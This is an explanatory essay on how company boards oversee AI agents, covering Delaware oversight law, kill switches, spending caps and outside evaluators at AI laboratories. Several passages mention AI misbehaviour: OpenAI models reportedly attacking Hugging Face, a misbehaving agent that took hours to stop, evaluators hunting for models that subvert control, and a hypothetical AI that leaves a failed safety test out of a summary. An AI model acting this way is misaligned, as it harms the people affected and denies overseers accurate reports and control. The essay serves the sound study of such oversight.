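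Kazakhstan's state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, gave its AI system, SKAI, a vote on its board. The company's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as an independent member that would make governance more transparent, drawing on board decisions since 2008 and other company documents. People still control much of what SKAI sees. Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) notes that human operators upload its materials and set up its part in meetings, and that Kazakh law allows only natural persons to be directors. Birchall reports that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

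An official account of that meeting, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), gives a rare look at what an AI director contributes. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. This was good news on a subject that the prime minister, who chairs the board, had just raised. The account also shows that the number of producers fell from 516 to 497, so the average producer received over 80% more. A sceptical director might have asked who was getting the extra money, but the account does not record anyone asking. It also lists only 414 contracts with the 516 producers in the earlier year. At least one of those numbers is probably wrong, though whoever wrote the account may have made the mistake.

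Samruk-Kazyna has since begun connecting the system to data beyond board documents. A platform called SKAI Data provides live production and financial figures from four of the fund's companies, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, and the fund planned to add the rest during 2026. This is much closer to the access Larcker and colleagues have in mind, although the figures still come from the companies the board oversees.

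On 11 November 2026, Kazakh authorities detained the fund's chief executive and the head of the national railway, which the fund owns, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, adds that the country's president has since alleged widespread corruption at the fund, going back to earlier managements. Smolina does not mention SKAI, and nobody outside the fund can tell whether SKAI flagged anything relevant. It might have had nothing to flag, since board papers rarely contain evidence of bribes.

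## What the law requires of directors

Directors of a US company may learn about a fault months after it began. Whether they have to pay for it depends mainly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated, which for large companies is usually Delaware. Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* cites 2022 figures that place about 68% of the Fortune 500 and 65% of the S&P 500 there. Suppose the invented manufacturer is also a Delaware company.

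### What a board may hand over

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law makes the board responsible for managing the company's business or directing others who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. At a large company, the board does nearly all of this by directing others. The section does not limit how many decisions they may make, or how quickly.

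Section 141(c) lets the board give a committee most of its own powers. The invented company's audit committee could approve a $6 million commitment between board meetings if the board had authorised it to. Only directors can sit on such a committee, and Delaware directors must be human. The board therefore could not give its powers to the purchasing agent this way, and the agent's authority has to come through management.

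Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees, board committees, or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Mojica argues that an AI system fits none of these categories, because the statute was written for reliance on a person with professional or expert competence, and every case so far has involved information that people produced.

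On that reading, a director who asked a chatbot about a merger and voted based on its answer would have no protection under 141(e). The argument matters less for ordinary board papers, because if the head of operations presents a summary that an AI system wrote, the directors are still relying on an officer, and the agent's log of orders is arguably a company record. Mojica leaves open what happens when directors rely on a human expert who relied on AI.

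### Delegation and abdication

A board may delegate work, but it may not abdicate its power to direct the company. The leading case is *Grimes v. Donald*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1996. The telephone equipment maker DSC Communications had given its chief executive, James Donald, a contract that made him responsible for running the company. If he concluded in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could leave with a large payment. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated because they could no longer afford to overrule him.

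The court disagreed. It treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgement like any other, and did not think an expensive payout took away the board's power to act.

The purchasing agent passes this test easily, since the board can tell the chief executive to lower its limit or switch it off tomorrow. The case would be harder after a few years, when the human buyers have left and nobody else knows how to keep the plant supplied. Switching off the agent might then stop production within days. Under the reasoning in *Grimes*, the board probably still would not have abdicated, because the directors would have the power to intervene even if they were afraid to use it.

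### The Moelis case

The abdication case that lawyers have discussed most in recent years involved the investment bank Moelis & Company. In 2014, one day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with Ken Moelis, its founder, chief executive and chairman, that required the board to get his written consent before taking 18 kinds of action.

A shareholder sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Laster (2024) ruled in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that the consent requirements violated section 141(a). He applied an older test from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, under which an arrangement is invalid if it substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own best judgement. The 18 categories covered almost everything a board might do, so the directors could manage the company only as far as Moelis allowed.

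The company had argued that every contract restricts a board. It said that an exclusive deal with one supplier stops a company from using another, and nobody calls that abdication. Laster answered that courts can tell a commercial contract from a rule about who governs the company, even if some cases are close. The Moelis agreement had no underlying commercial transaction, most of its terms bound the board instead of the company, and the board could not end it. He added that Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of the same rights by putting them in the company's charter.

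Much has happened to that ruling since.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Laster rules against the agreement | The consent requirements are invalid |
| August 2024 | Section 122(18) takes effect | Companies may make agreements of this kind with shareholders, though the section does not apply to lawsuits already under way |
| January 2026 | The Delaware Supreme Court reverses Laster | The shareholder sued too late |
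| May 2026 | The same court decides a similar case about BRP Group | The challenge fails as the Moelis one did |

Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) explains the reversal. An act that a company could never lawfully perform is void, and a shareholder can challenge it at any time. Moelis could have achieved the same result through its charter, so the court held that the agreement was voidable and that delay could defeat the claim. Shareholders had about three years to challenge the agreement as written, and this shareholder waited nine. Shareholders can still challenge a particular use of the agreement. In the later case, according to *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026), the plaintiff conceded that it was too late to challenge the agreement as written and tried to challenge its use instead.

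The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether Laster was right about abdication. The legislature overrode his result for agreements with shareholders, but section 122(18) gives a board no new power to hand its decisions to a software company. A five-year contract for the purchasing agent would normally count as an ordinary commercial deal, even if ending it early would be expensive. The contract would look more like the Moelis agreement if it let the supplier veto the board's choice of chief executive.

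### The duty of oversight

A board must still oversee the work it delegates. Lawyers often call this duty of oversight the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that paid about $250 million following a federal investigation into its payments to doctors. In the 1996 case *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen had only to decide whether a settlement with the company's shareholders was fair, but he also explained when directors might be liable for wrongdoing they had not known about.

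The Delaware Supreme Court adopted a version of his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Shareholders can bring two kinds of claim.

- In an information-systems claim, they must show that the directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- In a red-flags claim, they must show that the directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it or ignored its warnings.

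Both claims require proof that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The main cases since then show when judges have found that standard met and when they have not.

| Case | Conduct at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stone v. Ritter (2006) | A bank's controls against money laundering missed a fraud | Directors won |
| Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) | An ice-cream maker's board had no system for hearing about food safety | Claim went ahead |
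| Boeing (2021) | The board discussed a fatal crash and decided not to investigate | Claim went ahead |
| McDonald's (2023) | The head of human resources allegedly ignored signs of sexual harassment | Claim against him went ahead, but the court later dismissed the one against the directors |
| Teligent (2025) | A drug company's board had no system for hearing about safety regulation | Information-systems claim went ahead |
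| Boeing (2026) | The board received extensive safety reports before a panel blew out of a plane | Directors won |

When a claim "went ahead", the judge had accepted the shareholders' allegations for the sake of argument, which does not mean that anyone proved them.

*Marchand* arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The first judge dismissed the case because the company had a sanitation manual and its executives reported regularly to the board on operations. The Supreme Court revived it because the directors heard about food safety only when management chose to tell them. The court said directors have wide discretion over how to design a reporting system, but they must try to have one for the risks central to the business. Hunton's *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* quotes the court's finding that the board's meetings showed no sign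 of regular discussion of food safety.

The court also noted that Blue Bell's board had no schedule for considering food safety regularly, and gave quarterly or twice-yearly discussions as examples of such a schedule. Quarterly board meetings are therefore not too infrequent under Delaware law, even if an AI agent makes 252,000 purchases between them.

The Teligent case comes closest to the problem of filtered information. According to the allegations recounted in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2025), US drug inspectors found possible violations at the company's main laboratory in September 2016, days before a board meeting. The chief executive suggested mentioning the inspection in the slides, but his chief scientific officer preferred not to and wrote that they needed to be "aligned on what we say". The minutes first mention an inspection more than a year later, when the chief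 executive told the directors that he expected no harm to future approvals. The audit committee met 30 times between 2017 and 2021 without recording any discussion of drug regulation. Teligent went bankrupt in October 2021.

McCormick let the information-systems claim against the directors proceed but dismissed the red-flags claim against them. The board heard the warnings only as management described them, so it was hard to know whether the directors had recognised them as warnings. She observed that the two claims often undermine each other, because evidence that a board had no reporting system makes it harder to show that the board received a warning and ignored it. A separate red-flags claim proceeded against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who had seen the inspectors' letters.

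That part of the ruling rests on *McDonald's*, which confirmed that officers have oversight duties within their areas of responsibility. An officer who sees a red flag must deal with it or report it upwards. McCormick dismissed the claims against Teligent's finance chief, partly because drug safety was not his area.

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Carelessness is much easier to prove than bad faith, but it rarely costs a director money. Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from damages for breaching their duty of care, and most large companies' charters do. The protection does not cover bad faith, which counts as disloyalty. Shareholders who want damages from directors over a disaster therefore have to allege that the directors knowingly neglected their duties.

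Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf have usually seen few of its records. They can demand some before suing, but a 2025 amendment mostly limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The emails in the Teligent case came out because the bankrupt company itself was suing, through an administrator who had its files. Shareholders of the invented manufacturer would probably see the line on page 60 of the board papers but none of the agent's messages to suppliers.

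A board that receives a lot of information is also well protected from liability. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight because workers had removed its bolts during a repair, without recording it, and not put them back. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) explains why shareholders lost their suit over the board's oversight. They had listed reports to the board over 95 pages of their complaint and called many of them ignored warnings. Justice Morgan Zurn saw the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job. Some of the alleged warnings had nothing to do with the panel, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) quotes her conclusion that directors are not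 liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized".

In the 2021 Boeing case, the directors had learned of the first crash from outside, discussed it and declined to investigate. After a second crash, Boeing added a board safety committee and expanded its reporting. These changes did not prevent the later failure to reinstall the bolts, but they did much to defeat the later claim.

The kind of harm also matters. Directors may take business risks that turn out badly, but they may not let the company break the law. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) describes a ruling on the investment firm B. Riley Financial in which the court refused to use the duty of oversight to second-guess a failed investment or blame directors for wrongdoing at another company. If the purchasing agent overpays by 1%, the $5 million a quarter is probably just a business loss. A stockbroker's directors would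 be in a worse position if they knew the firm lacked the automatic blocks required under the SEC's market access rule, because they would be tolerating a breach of the law.

Very few of these claims reach trial. An $8 billion claim against directors and officers of Meta went to trial in July 2025 and settled the next day. On Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal scholar Yehonatan Shiman describes it as perhaps the first such trial to involve a director of a public company. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

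### A weak bolt between two meetings

Suppose the invented company makes brake assemblies. Its board meets quarterly and has a sound written policy that an engineer must approve every safety-critical part. Two days after a meeting, the purchasing agent starts buying a cheaper bolt that nobody has marked as safety-critical in the catalogue. The orders are small, and no alert goes off. The directors learn of the problem twelve weeks later, on the day brakes fail, two people die, and the company begins an $80 million recall.

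| Claim | What the shareholders would need to show | This board's position |
|---|---|---|
| Abdication | The directors gave up the power to control the agent | Strong, since they could have stopped it at any time |
| Information systems | The directors made no good-faith effort to hear regularly about product safety | Depends on what they received besides the policy |
| Red flags | The directors knew of a serious warning and deliberately did nothing | Strong until the day they learned, weaker if they then delay |
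| Knowing breach of law | The directors decided to let the company break safety rules | Strong, unless they approved it |
| Gross negligence | The directors were extremely careless | Strong, because the charter usually rules out damages |

The information-systems claim is the most dangerous for these directors, and the written policy helps them less than they might expect. The claim would almost certainly fail if a committee received a quarterly safety report that covered the parts the agent buys, even if every report missed the bolt. But the company starts to resemble Blue Bell, which also had a good manual, if the board adopted the policy two years ago and its minutes have not mentioned safety since.

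The twelve-week delay is not a breach in itself. It could even help the directors, because they cannot have ignored a warning that had not reached them. They would have had a warning if the papers for the last meeting had reported that the agent ordered three of the 100 unsafe parts planted to test it. Directors who responded by asking for a fix and a date would be fairly safe even if the fix failed. If they read the figure and did nothing, the shareholders would have the start of a case, but they would still have to show that the directors understood the danger and chose not to act.

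The head of operations could be more exposed to liability than the board. If he saw the test result and left it out of the papers, his position would be much like that of Teligent's executives. But if an AI system left the result out of the summary it wrote for him, he may not have known about it either, and there would be no email in which two people agreed on what to omit. The board could then miss a serious warning without anyone having acted in bad faith.

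### Liability and control

Whether the directors are liable and whether their tools work are separate questions, and the answers often differ.

| What happens | Are the directors likely to be liable? | Did the board's tools control the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The bolt fails, and the board had regular safety reports | No | No |
| The bolt fails, and the board had no safety reports | Possibly | No |
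| The agent overpays by 1% for years | No | No |
| The board has no safety reports but is lucky, and nothing fails | No, because there is no harm to sue over | No |
| A test catches the bolt, and an engineer blocks it | No | Yes |

Directors have good reason to care about their legal liability. Sidley recommends that boards maintain and document oversight processes, including active committees, and a board that follows this advice will be safer in court. But a record that the directors discussed AI purchasing for 20 minutes would not make anyone more likely to catch an unsafe bolt, so the directors could win in court while the AI agent keeps buying the wrong parts.

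The gap is partly deliberate. If directors had to pay for every failure of control, few capable people would take the job for a director's fee, and those who did might refuse sensible risks. Delaware's courts rely mainly on shareholders, who can replace directors, and regulators, who can punish the company, to get good results.

### What scholars expect AI to change

In *Algorithmic Oversight*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that directors' existing duty is adequate for AI. The legal standard stays the same, but the way directors prove their good faith changes. In his view, they need not understand how a model works, but they should know where the company relies on AI to detect problems, who is responsible for it, and how well it performs. Directors cannot have consciously ignored a warning that the system failed to give.

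Matera adds another kind of red flag, a sign that the monitoring itself has stopped working, which applies well to AI. At the invented company, the detector's alerts might fall from 98 a day to 60 for no known reason, or suppliers might complain about problems the detector missed. Directors who learned of either and did nothing could be acting in bad faith. This is practical because a board can follow one number, such as the daily alert count, without reading any alerts, as long as someone includes that number in the board papers.

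Mojica is less satisfied with the current standard. She imagines a monitoring system that detects only 40% of illegal payments. A board that installed it has not utterly failed to set up a system, so it may escape liability even though most of the payments go through. McCormick's opinion partly answers this concern, because she looked for some evidence that a reporting system was effective, not just that one existed. But a poor system would probably still protect directors who honestly believed in it.

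Peter Kahl argues that directors may delegate operations but not responsibility for the criteria by which the company frames, ranks and supervises its actions. The invented company's board could let the agent choose bolts, but it would have to take responsibility for the rule on how much safety, if any, the agent may trade for a lower price. Such rules are few enough for a part-time board to review.

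Kahl's limit is less certain as a statement of current law. The agreements in *Grimes* and *Moelis* restricted what the directors could do later, but a board that has never looked at the agent's settings has restricted nothing, because it can still ask to see them at the next meeting. Kahl also expects lawsuits over the duty of oversight to become perhaps the main way AI governance enters company law. That seems more likely, since those cases depend on what directors tried to find out.

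Under the business judgement rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith and on an informed basis. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) point out that this restraint assumes the directors made the decision. They worry that if directors only approve what a system recommends and cannot question it, the rule may end up protecting them when they have abdicated their role. They also warn that oversight could turn into what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which documents replace judgement.

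They would keep the rule for boards whose AI tools inform human judgement without replacing it, and they do not want to invent new duties. Their warning also applies to Matera's advice, because a company can produce minutes, performance reviews and validation reports without anyone thinking hard. Matera wants these records to reflect real engagement, but a judge reading them years later may struggle to tell whether they do. In the 2026 Boeing case, the amount and depth of reporting counted in the directors' favour. That was reasonable, but it also rewards boards for collecting reports.

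Some critics think the duty is already too broad. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, has called *Caremark* a mistake and argued against extending it to environmental and social risks. Matera notes that the extension to officers in *McDonald's* remains disputed. The duty may still be growing. Cadwalader's *Court Of Chancery Opens The Door For Expanded Caremark Liability* (2026) describes a recent ruling that could make directors liable for failing to oversee workplace misconduct. Delaware also competes with Nevada and Texas for companies, and a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* warned that a judgment that made directors' jobs harder could hurt the state in that competition.

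Others think the duty is too lenient. *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that standards such as "utter failure" may no longer be defensible when advanced analytics could help directors foresee serious risks.

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman studied lawsuits over directors' duty of oversight and found that the duty has changed how boards behave but seldom leads courts to impose liability. This gives little support to critics who fear ruinous judgments. Their concern about boards' time is better founded, because directors who overestimate the risk of liability may spend their few hours together on reports meant mainly to protect themselves. An AI agent could make this worse by creating far more to report.

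### British, Australian and European rules

British and Australian directors face a stricter standard on paper. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires them to use independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence, so claimants do not need to prove bad faith. After the trader Nick Leeson ruined Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified several of its directors from running companies. The judge held that directors may delegate but must continue to supervise, and must know enough about the business to do so. In the case of the weak bolt, a court would consider whether a reasonably careful board would have asked how the agent recognises safety parts. However, British shareholders seldom sue directors, and disqualification is more common than damages.

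Under Australia's Corporations Act, directors who delegate a power remain responsible for how the delegate uses it, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate was reliable and competent. The Act was written with people in mind, so its application to an AI agent is uncertain, but a board that had never seen a test of the agent would find this defence hard to use. In 2011, the country's companies regulator won a court case against the directors of the property group Centro, who had approved accounts that wrongly classified large short-term debts. The directors had relied on management and the auditors, and their board papers were very long. The judge did not accept the length as an excuse, because a board can control how much information it receives.

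The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that make or use them. Montagnani and Passador stress that it places no duties directly on boards, though directors have to authorise and supervise whatever the company does to comply. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, the developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The company using it must assign that task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules address whether human control works, a question Delaware's courts mostly leave to the board.

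The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If the invented company operated in Europe, these duties would apply to a system that ranked its job applicants, but probably not to its purchasing agent, because buying machine parts is not on the high-risk list.

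## Ways to oversee the company between meetings

A manufacturer whose agent only buys machine parts has to decide for itself how quickly someone must be able to stop it. A short calculation gives a starting point:

faulty decisions per day × days until someone finds and stops the fault × loss per faulty decision ≤ loss the board will accept

Suppose the invented company's directors will accept a loss of $5 million from any one fault. If the agent pays $20 too much on each of its 4,000 daily purchases, the company loses $80,000 a day and reaches that limit after 62.5 working days, almost a full quarter. If every $2,000 purchase is worthless, the company loses $8 million a day and reaches the limit about five hours into an eight-hour day.

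| Fault | Loss per working day | Time until the loss reaches $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 1% too much | $80,000 | 62.5 working days |
| A fake supplier sends worthless parts | $180,000 | 28 working days |
| Weak bolts lead to an $80 million recall | $1.3 million | Under 4 working days |
| Every purchase is worthless | $8 million | 5 hours |
| The agent orders ten times too much | $72 million | 33 minutes |

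The figure for the bolts spreads the cost of the recall evenly over the 60 working days before anyone noticed the fault. The last row assumes that suppliers take nothing back.

More frequent board meetings would reduce the loss from the overpayment. The overpayment takes about 35 working days (51 calendar days) to show up in the figures and get into the board papers, so the company would lose about $5.3 million on average before the directors heard with four meetings a year, and $4.2 million with seven. But even if the board met every evening, the company could lose $8 million on worthless purchases between meetings.

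In *Governing What We Don't Fully Understand*, Mahidhara calls quarterly reviews of continuously running AI a structural mismatch that diligence cannot fully resolve. That is true of the faults at the bottom of the table, but a quarterly board can tolerate a fault that costs $20 each time it occurs, provided the board gets its figures promptly.

The calculation works only for losses that a board would accept for some amount of money, so directors cannot use it to decide how many days of weak bolts are tolerable if people may die. Several faults can also occur at once. Nobody knows the loss per decision before a fault happens, so the directors would have to choose a few plausible faults and plan for those.

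### Automatic stops

For the board to control an automatic stop, the directors have to approve both what it measures and the level that triggers it, and decide who may change either and who may restart the agent. Otherwise management could loosen the stop by changing the measurement, as happened with JPMorgan's limit when the bank adopted a new risk model.

The exposure calculation helps to set the spending cap. An agent might normally spend $8 million a day, at $1 million an hour. If it starts the day ordering ten times too much, a daily cap of $10 million would stop it only after an hour, with $9 million wasted. An hourly cap of $2 million, twice the normal rate, would stop it after 12 minutes, with $1.8 million wasted.

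Financial markets have the most experience with such stops. The rule that Knight Capital broke requires US brokers to block orders that exceed set totals. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. Regulators, exchanges and managers set these stops, so a board that set one itself would have few examples to copy.

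EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a 'heartbeat'* (2026) advises directors to ask management for a kill switch, ways to undo an agent's changes, and an incident plan that staff have rehearsed, all within 90 days and with a named executive responsible. Agents with a "heartbeat", a feature of some newer ones, start up on their own, check for work and carry on without an instruction. If the purchasing agent worked like this at its usual pace from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, it would spend $64 million before anyone came in, and a kill switch that a person has to press would be little help.

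The software for a stop is cheap, and the company can test it by tripping the stop on purpose once a quarter. The stop's main weakness is that it reacts only to what it measures. An agent that buys worthless goods at its normal pace of $1 million an hour would not trip a spending cap. If deliveries take five working days, the company would commit $40 million before warehouse staff opened the first box.

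Changing the payment terms would help more here than any stop. If the company paid only after inspecting the goods, a worthless order might cost $50 in handling instead of $2,000, and the $5 million would last 25 working days.

A stop also halts only the company's own systems. Reid and colleagues urge companies to recognise the limits of what they can control alone, because their agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents. The manufacturer can halt its own agent at 10 a.m., but suppliers' systems may keep filling orders they accepted at 9.59 unless the contracts allow cancellation.

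### Caps on volume and on actions that cannot be undone

EY also recommends limiting how fast an agent can make changes and how many it can make at once, but gives no numbers. Rearranging the exposure calculation produces one:

most purchases per day = acceptable loss / (days until stopped × loss per purchase)

If the company needs five days to discover that the agent's purchases are worthless, it can let the agent make only 500 a day. People would have to place the other 3,500 orders. At 40 orders a day each, that would take 88 buyers, nearly the whole department that the agent was supposed to replace.

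Narrower caps cost the company much less. For example, it could let the agent order no more than $50,000 of goods from any new supplier until someone has inspected the first delivery. The fake supplier that took $180,000 a day would then get $50,000 in total, and fraudsters would need a hundred fake suppliers to take $5 million.

Orders that the company cannot cancel are another good candidate. If the agent may place five a day, at up to $10,000 each, it can commit at most $3.15 million this way in a quarter. Even if every order were worthless, the loss would still be within the board's limit when the directors next met.

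Neither cap would catch the $3 bolts, so the company would have to limit something else too, such as the number of brake assemblies it ships before an engineer tests a new part. Caps also depend on correct labels, so the ordering software should get the cancellation terms from the contract rather than from the agent.

### Meetings that an event sets off

Boards can already hold special meetings, but somebody has to decide to call one. A board could remove that choice by listing in advance the events that require the chair to call a meeting within, say, two working days. The invented company's list might include an automatic stop that lasts more than a day, a suspected fraud above $1 million, and an unexplained fall in the number of alerts from the detector.

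Over two working days, overpayment costs $160,000, which hardly matters, but worthless purchases cost $16 million, so the agent has to stay at least partly halted until the directors have met. The meeting is useful mainly for decisions that follow a stop, such as whether to restart the agent, tell customers or hire an investigator.

False alarms can use up a lot of directors' time. If each event on the list has a 1% chance of happening on any day for some harmless reason, a list of ten would cause about six unnecessary meetings a quarter, and directors would start skipping them. A list of two or three serious events would cause one or two.

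A short list of events that trigger a board meeting will leave some out. Mahidhara suggests asking management to work through scenarios in which a system fails, produces biased results or receives bad data, and to present the findings to the board. The directors could use the same scenarios to check their list, by asking on which day of each one it would have triggered a meeting.

### A committee or a director with power to halt

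Delaware law allows a board committee of one director, so the board could let a single member halt the agent at any hour, without the two-day wait for the full board. Three directors might share the duty, each on call for 21 of the quarter's 63 working days. The director on call could stop some or all of the agent's work but could not tell it what to buy. Management could restart the work only with the consent of that director or the full board.

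This might be fast enough to stop worthless purchases once somebody had noticed them. OpenAI needed nearly three hours to stop one misbehaving agent with its own staff on hand. A similar delay would leave about two of the five hours to find the director and convince her. That would be far too slow to stop an agent ordering ten times too much.

The best-known committee with a comparable power is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It can halt the release of a model, under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. But a model can do harm before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and tests of the finished model could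 not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Critics also question how independent the committee can be. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the profit-making company. Zico Kolter, who has chaired the committee, is one of the two who do not. The overlap matters more for independence from investors than from executives, because a director with no job at OpenAI may still have a duty to increase its value.

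A committee can only halt what it hears about. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told them that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are an unreliable source of early warnings, so a board would be unwise to depend on them alone.

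### Monitors who work for the board

Many companies already employ internal auditors, whose job is to tell directors things that management might leave out. They usually report their findings to the audit committee, although an executive often sets their pay and budget. The invented company's audit committee could ask its auditors to check the purchasing agent without going through the head of operations.

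Suppose an auditor picks 400 random orders from the latest week each month and compares each price with outside quotes. At ten minutes per order, the check would take only a little over eight working days, and it would reveal an average overpayment of $20. The fault could run for about 30 working days before the auditor reported it, costing the company $2.4 million, but this is a better result than the company would get from seven board meetings a year.

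The auditor would be no use against a fault that costs $5 million in an afternoon. She might also miss problems that outside quotes do not show, such as a fairly priced bolt that is too weak. An AI system could read far more orders than she can, but like any AI checker, it might share blind spots with the AI it checks.

Her usefulness also depends on who can dismiss her. Since 2002, US law has made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing outside auditors, because auditors had become too anxious to please the executives who hired them. A company can apply the same arrangement to the people who check its AI agents, but no general US law requires it to.

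### Outside assessors at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have recently begun to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace.

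METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can no longer veto them. Anthropic had the right to veto an earlier review of its August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. It can still remove confidential information. In the first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that this evidence had been removed.

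A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the full report, because the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

That reason would not justify withholding anything from Anthropic's own directors, who have to protect its secrets anyway. A monitor that reports to a board can therefore disclose much more than one that reports to the public. It is unclear whether METR gives Anthropic's board an unredacted version.

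OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their terms differ.

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), looking for attempts by models to subvert the company's control over them. It will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
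- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

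Transluce has the clearest route to a board. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings and that Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to it. The public will get less, because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access.

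Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), directors at more companies would receive findings from outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee should receive reports from everyone in the first three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

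The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a committee could meet on time in January without an audit to read.

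| Monitor | Who receives the findings | Does a board receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The public, after redactions | Unclear |
| Apollo Research and METR at OpenAI | The public, after redactions | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The board committee in full, and the public in part | Yes |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The board committee | Yes, if the company keeps its promise |

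None of these monitors is guaranteed continued access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to check the company and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He adds that METR's staff have closer social ties to AI companies than the rules for accountants would permit. METR acknowledges such ties and shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, so it does not stop a company from revoking access.

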